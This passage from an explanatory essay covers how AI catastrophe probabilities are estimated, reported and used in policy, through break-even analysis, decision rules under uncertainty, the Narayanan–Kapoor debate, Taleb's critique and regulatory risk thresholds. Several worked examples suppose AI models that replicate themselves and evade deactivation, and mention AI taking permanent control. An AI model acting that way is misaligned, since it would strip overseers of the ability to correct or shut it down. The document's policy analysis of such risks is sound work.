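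Coarse categories therefore distort estimates of AI catastrophe more than these scores suggest. The tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, would both become 7%. Rounding to whole percentages would turn the superforecasters' median into zero. Rounding to one significant figure would turn it into 0.4%, and never changes an estimate by more than a factor of 1.5. It also avoids implying that anyone can tell 0.38% from 0.39%.

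There is no direct evidence that even one significant figure is meaningful for risks this small. But a forecaster who is unsure of 0.4% can still tell readers more than "very unlikely" does, by reporting the figure and adding that another week's work might move it up or down by a factor of ten.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale assigns phrases to ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is.

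The IPCC's distinction between likelihood and confidence would be useful for AI risk. A 1% estimate based on thousands of similar cases and a 1% estimate based on a disputed argument give the same likelihood but deserve very different levels of confidence. The IPCC's phrases for likelihood would be less useful, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and one in a billion, and readers tend to interpret even "very likely" as only 65% to 75%. The IPCC also normally states likelihoods only for findings in which it has high confidence, and few estimates of AI catastrophe would meet that standard.

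A numerical range can serve the same purpose as the confidence scale if the forecaster explains what the range means. It works best alongside a central estimate. If a forecaster says only "1% to 30%", one reader may assume the midpoint of 15.5%, while another who thinks in orders of magnitude may assume about 6%. A forecaster who has no central estimate can say so.

A complete report of an estimate might look like this:

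| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Deadline | End of 2100 |
| Conditions | None, so the estimate includes the chance that powerful AI never arrives |
| Central estimate | 5% |
| Range | 1% to 20% |
| Meaning of the range | An 80% chance that the forecaster's estimate would fall here after another 100 hours of research |
| What would change it | To 15% if an independent body finds by 2030 that AI models can replicate and evade deactivation, to 4% if none does |

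Readers can check a report like this for consistency. The last row implies that the forecaster thinks the finding has about a 9% chance, because (0.09 × 15%) + (0.91 × 4%) is about 5%. A forecaster who considered the finding 50% likely would have to change one of the other numbers.

Forecasters can probably admit this much uncertainty without losing the public's trust. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarizes research on the subject. When communicators stated their uncertainty in numbers, people became less confident in the figure, as they should, but didn't lose trust in its source.

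## How can a decision use an estimate this uncertain?

A government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure may only need to know whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is above or below a certain figure. A forecaster's range of 1% to 20% is precise enough if that figure is 0.1%, but not if it is 10%, which falls inside the range.

### The break-even probability

A measure's break-even probability is the one at which its expected benefit equals its cost:

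break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (loss from the disaster × share of the risk removed)

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and a measure would cut its probability by a hundredth, for example from 3% to 2.97%. At a price of $10 billion, the measure is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 1%. At $1 billion, it is worth buying if the probability is above 0.1%.

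The table applies this to the 2022 tournament's two median estimates for extinction from AI and David Thorstad's estimate for existential catastrophe, all from earlier sections.

| Probability of disaster | Expected benefit | Worth $10 billion? | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | $30 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3.8 billion | No | Yes |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | $200,000 | No | No |

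The AI experts and the superforecasters disagree about the $10 billion measure, but both groups could support the cheaper one without settling their argument about the risk. Thorstad would reject both measures.

The other numbers in the formula matter as much as the probability. An estimate of $100 trillion is far too low for the loss from human extinction. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, and at that rate the loss from eight billion deaths would be about a thousand times as large. The break-even probability of the $10 billion measure would then fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

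The share of the risk that a measure removes is also a guess. If the measure removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, the break-even probability is ten times higher. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) describes the effectiveness of the available legal and policy measures as uncertain. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, who wrote the paper, ran a Delphi study with 24 US-based experts to look for the most promising measures.

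The example also leaves out side effects. If the $1 billion measure delayed useful products worth another $5 billion, its break-even probability would rise to 0.6%, and the superforecasters and the AI experts would disagree again.

Some measures could raise the risk. A strict licensing law, for example, might push AI development into countries with weaker rules. Suppose the law has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 3% of its value and a 40% chance of raising it by 2%. On average, it cuts the risk by 1%. But if the chances are 30% and 70%, it raises the risk by 0.5% on average. The law is then unjustified however likely disaster is, and it does more harm when disaster is more likely. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can therefore disagree about whether to pass the law because they expect it to have different effects.

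### The case for keeping these probabilities out of policy

Break-even analysis still requires someone to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody can do this well enough to guide governments. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, doesn't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decisions. But it argues that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would leave everyone who benefits from open models worse off.

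Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. One is induction from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is close enough for insurance. Political events are harder to match with past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that induction doesn't work at all. In their view, animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

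The reference classes in Freitas-Groff's collection gave probabilities of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which supports their complaint. But even that range could settle some decisions, since every figure in it would justify a measure that breaks even at a probability of 0.005%.

Deductive estimates come from a reliable model of how the event would happen, such as the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain, but those estimates concern when such AI might arrive, not whether anyone could control it.

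That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, because it can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that they never go below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

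Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions far outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. That is still hundreds of times more than any tournament has asked, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

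### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling the risk "negligible" is an estimate, and so is claiming that restrictions would increase it without saying by how much. Numbers also help people follow a changing situation. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still announcing that there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February.

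The Ukraine forecasts are weak evidence about AI extinction, because forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and had many earlier invasions to learn from. In Hickman's other example, which is closer to the subject, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a present estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic reports. The mistake supports Hickman's case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

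Declining to act also implies an estimate. Anyone who accepts the other figures in the example but rejects the $1 billion measure acts as if the risk were below 0.1%. A reader of the essay similarly objected that forecasts too unreliable to justify restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader asked why policies must help if the risk is negligible but need not help if it is high.

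Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. They therefore examine reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out reasons why they might underestimate it. This principle is reasonable in a liberal democracy, but it is a political one rather than a finding about the risk. It is also easier to apply to a ban on open models than to public spending on safety research, which restricts nobody.

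Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Break-even analysis requires the probability of disaster without the precaution being evaluated. For asteroids, this is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect one. For AI, it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean, because companies already try to make their products controllable so that they can sell them. Two forecasters who both say 3% may therefore have assumed very different amounts of safety work.

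Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They also make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, through research funding, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone.

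Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme would appeal to people who fear extinction, since better evidence would help them too. But resilience is of limited use once a system has taken permanent control. How far a government can rely on resilience therefore depends on the probability of that outcome, which Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to avoid using.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed rules for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single figure. Suppose a government thinks the risk of the $100 trillion disaster is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. It can do nothing, take a light measure that costs $20 billion and removes a fifth of the risk, or take a heavy measure that costs $2 trillion and removes half. The table adds the cost of each option to the expected loss that remains:

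| Option | Total if the risk is 0.01% | Total if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 billion | $10,000 billion | $3,000 billion |
| Light measure | $28 billion | $8,020 billion | $1,020 billion |
| Heavy measure | $2,005 billion | $7,000 billion | $1,995 billion |

If the government had a single probability, it would choose the option with the lowest expected total. It would do nothing if the probability were below 0.1%, take the light measure between 0.1% and 6.6%, and take the heavy measure above 6.6%.

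One rule for ranges is to judge each option by the probability that gives it the worst expected result. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard form in 1989. Here that probability is 10% for every option, so the government takes the heavy measure. The rule can be far too cautious, because the choice depends only on the most pessimistic estimate in the range. If the range stopped at 5%, the government would take the light measure.

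The rule can also be too permissive. Suppose one adviser thinks disaster is 99% likely whatever anyone does. On that estimate, every measure wastes money. The estimate is also the worst case for all three options, so a government that included it in its range would do nothing.

Planning for a bad scenario is a smaller step than acting as if it were likely. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that policymakers have often foreseen the trends behind major upheavals but failed to plan for the most difficult forms they could take. A government can write and rehearse a contingency plan at little cost, even for an event it considers improbable.

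A second rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost. If the risk is 10%, a government that did nothing would be $3 trillion worse off than with the heavy measure. If the risk is 0.01%, the heavy measure would waste almost $2 trillion. The light measure has the smallest maximum regret, about $1 trillion, so the government would choose it.

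An option's regret depends on the other options on the list. Suppose someone proposes a near-total ban on advanced AI that costs $4.5 trillion and removes 90% of the risk. The government wouldn't choose the ban, because its maximum regret is large. But at a risk of 10% the ban would have been the best option, which raises the regret of the light measure to $2.5 trillion, so the government would switch to the heavy measure. If the ban isn't on the list, an opponent of regulation could give doing nothing the smallest maximum regret by adding a scenario in which both original measures also destroy $4 trillion of benefits.

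### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, starts from a proposed policy instead of a probability. Analysts run the policy through many scenarios, look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely those conditions are, if they ask at all.

In the example, the government might count a policy as good enough if it comes within $1 trillion of the best option. Doing nothing passes this test when the risk is below 5.1%, the heavy measure passes when the risk is above 3.3%, and the light measure passes at any risk up to 9.9%. The analysts would then vary the other assumptions. If the light measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, it passes only up to 6.6%. The light measure therefore fails the test if the risk is high and the measure works badly. The government could adopt the light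 measure now and prepare the heavy one, which it would introduce if, say, an independent body finds that AI models can copy themselves and evade deactivation.

Willis, Anu Narayanan of RAND and colleagues (2024) recommended this approach to the US government in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Congress had required an assessment in 2022 of six dangers, including AI, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. The researchers gave probabilities where records allowed, such as about 1 in 15,000 a year for a supervolcanic eruption. They gave none for AI because there is little evidence and almost no rigorous modelling, and they doubted that a structured elicitation of expert judgment would fix this for a risk so new.

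Instead they described how each disaster might unfold, which shows where someone could intervene even if nobody knows how likely the disaster is. They advise governments to assemble a portfolio of actions, prefer those that help against several dangers at once, test the portfolio against many scenarios and adjust it as evidence arrives. They also warn that precautions can block beneficial uses of a technology. AI was the hardest of the six to plan for. It was the only one for which they found no technical or logistical options ready to use, and they considered planning for recovery inapplicable because the possible outcomes were too uncertain.

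Analysts who leave out probabilities still have to judge them. Willis and colleagues list AI among the increasing risks in a table of trends for the next decade, but write in the same chapter that the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence. Choosing scenarios also requires judging what is plausible. If analysts include every disaster anyone can imagine, no affordable policy will succeed in all of them, but if they leave out the scenarios in which AI escapes control, doing nothing may easily succeed in the rest. Analysts who simply count the scenarios in which a policy succeeds are treating all scenarios as equally likely.

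Some actions are worthwhile whatever the risk turns out to be. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to discuss such "no-regrets" steps for artificial general intelligence. Its *Converging Risks* also recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and work across a range of futures. No-regrets steps are easy to defend, but a government that took only those would be too permissive. It would reject the light measure, which would lose $18 billion if the risk were 0.01% but save nearly $2 trillion if it were 10%.

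### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no forecasts

All these examples assumed a disaster of fixed size. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argues that real disasters have no typical size, and that yes-or-no forecasts are therefore a poor guide to action. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. The bet is sensible if a rise is likely but would be small, and a fall is unlikely but could be enormous.

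The expected loss from disasters above some threshold has two parts:

expected loss = (threshold × probability of passing it) + extra loss from disasters that go far beyond it

A yes-or-no forecast covers only the first part. How much it misses depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a million people, with a ceiling of eight billion deaths, and that disasters follow a power law:

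| A disaster ten times as deadly is rarer by a factor of | Average deaths if the million is passed | Expected deaths at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| 32 | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 10 | 9 million | 90,000 |
| 3 | 89 million | 890,000 |

The forecast is 1% in every row, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of about 60. Someone could forecast very well whether a disaster will pass a million deaths and still be badly wrong about how much to spend on preventing it. Taleb doubted the psychological finding that people overestimate rare dangers for the same reason. People who seem to exaggerate the probability of a flood may be allowing for how bad a flood can get.

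Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to Taleb in 2022 that he had set up a false dichotomy. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) reports their position as being that yes-or-no forecasts can still provide information about tail risks. Taleb and colleagues answered that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the disaster. In the last row of the table, a tenfold error in the probability corresponds to about a hundredfold error in the size. Taleb and colleagues include pandemics and wars among the hazards whose sizes vary this much. They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help any decision-maker. It would if a measure's break-even probability were 16%, but such cases must be rare.

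Taleb's mathematics is right, but it matters less the closer the threshold is to the worst possible outcome. He treats death tolls as if they had no upper limit because he considers the limit remote. AI extinction is at or near that limit, since by definition it kills nearly everyone. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity can get at most ten times worse. The mathematics matters much more for the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths, because the toll could be 8,000 times higher.

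Asking about several thresholds also recovers much of the missing information about severity. The forecaster in the earlier example gave 10% to at least a million deaths, 1% to at least 800 million and 0.1% to extinction. Leaving aside disasters with fewer than a million deaths, these answers imply between about 15 million and 152 million expected deaths. More thresholds would narrow the range. Yes-or-no questions can therefore convey some information about severity, though adding thresholds doesn't make the forecasts accurate.

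### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A catastrophe can kill no more people than are alive at the time, but the loss is far larger if we also count people who would otherwise have been born. In 2013 Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ human lives in future. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives.

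Break-even analysis then no longer rules anything out. If each of those lives is valued at $1 million, it would be worth spending $100 trillion to cut even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The same arithmetic would favour any other project that someone claims might save the far future, however weak the claim.

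It also provides no stable guidance on AI. Slowing AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, for example by delaying a technology that would have stopped an engineered plague. Whether to slow AI then depends on which of these tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

One option is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and people can evade it by dividing a risk into pieces. A hundred separate hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing disaster, would all fall below Buffon's cut-off, although together they carry about a 0.5% chance of disaster.

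Another response is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter. Someone who does so must sometimes refuse a slightly higher risk, no matter how large the benefit offered in return. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory has at least one of three uncomfortable consequences. Either tiny probabilities of huge gains can outweigh any certain good, or the theory is excessively timid in the way just described, or A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

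Most arguments for reducing AI risk don't need such numbers. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the $1 billion measure is worth its cost even without counting future people. The comparison with Pascal is fair for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and still wants it to be the world's first priority, but not for someone who puts it at 3%. The dispute with that person is about whether 3% is believable.

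### Risk thresholds for AI

Regulators in some industries set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor each year. Aviation authorities require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to MIT Sloan, Neil Thompson, a researcher on the 2026 Delphi study, said these industries would treat the study's 10% risks as intolerable.

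The nuclear target is for one reactor. Across about 94 American reactors over five years, it permits nearly a 5% chance of at least one damaged core, which isn't far below 10%. But a damaged core may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island, and so fall far short of the Delphi study's catastrophic level. The nuclear figures also come from models that engineers have checked against thousands of reactor-years, while the AI figures are averages of expert opinion.

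Some researchers have proposed similar limits for AI. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three MIT students suggested that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, who said he approved the first nuclear test after putting the chance of a runaway reaction at slightly less than three in a million. Compton's colleagues could calculate that chance from physics, but a company would have to rely on the contested methods described in earlier sections. The same year, researchers at SaferAI proposed using probabilities less directly. A developer would first set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, then translate it into limits on what its models can do and requirements for its safeguards.

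The thresholds that companies and governments adopted in 2025 mostly avoid probabilities:

| Framework | What triggers action or scrutiny | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity | No numerical limit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each company defines by its models' capabilities | Companies estimate probability and severity, but the code sets no maximum |
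| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Capabilities that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |

Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test for them before releasing a model, whereas nobody can check whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%. But whoever sets the threshold still has to decide how much danger is too much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk, for example, experts thought that an AI able to match top virologists would make a deadly epidemic five times as likely. A company that required extra safeguards at that level of capability would in effect be treating that increase as unacceptable.

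Capability tests can also be a poor guide to danger. AI's success on the virology test, for instance, did not carry over to novices in the laboratory. A company might impose safeguards it didn't need if it relied only on the test, or overlook the help AI could give someone with more training if it relied only on the laboratory trial.
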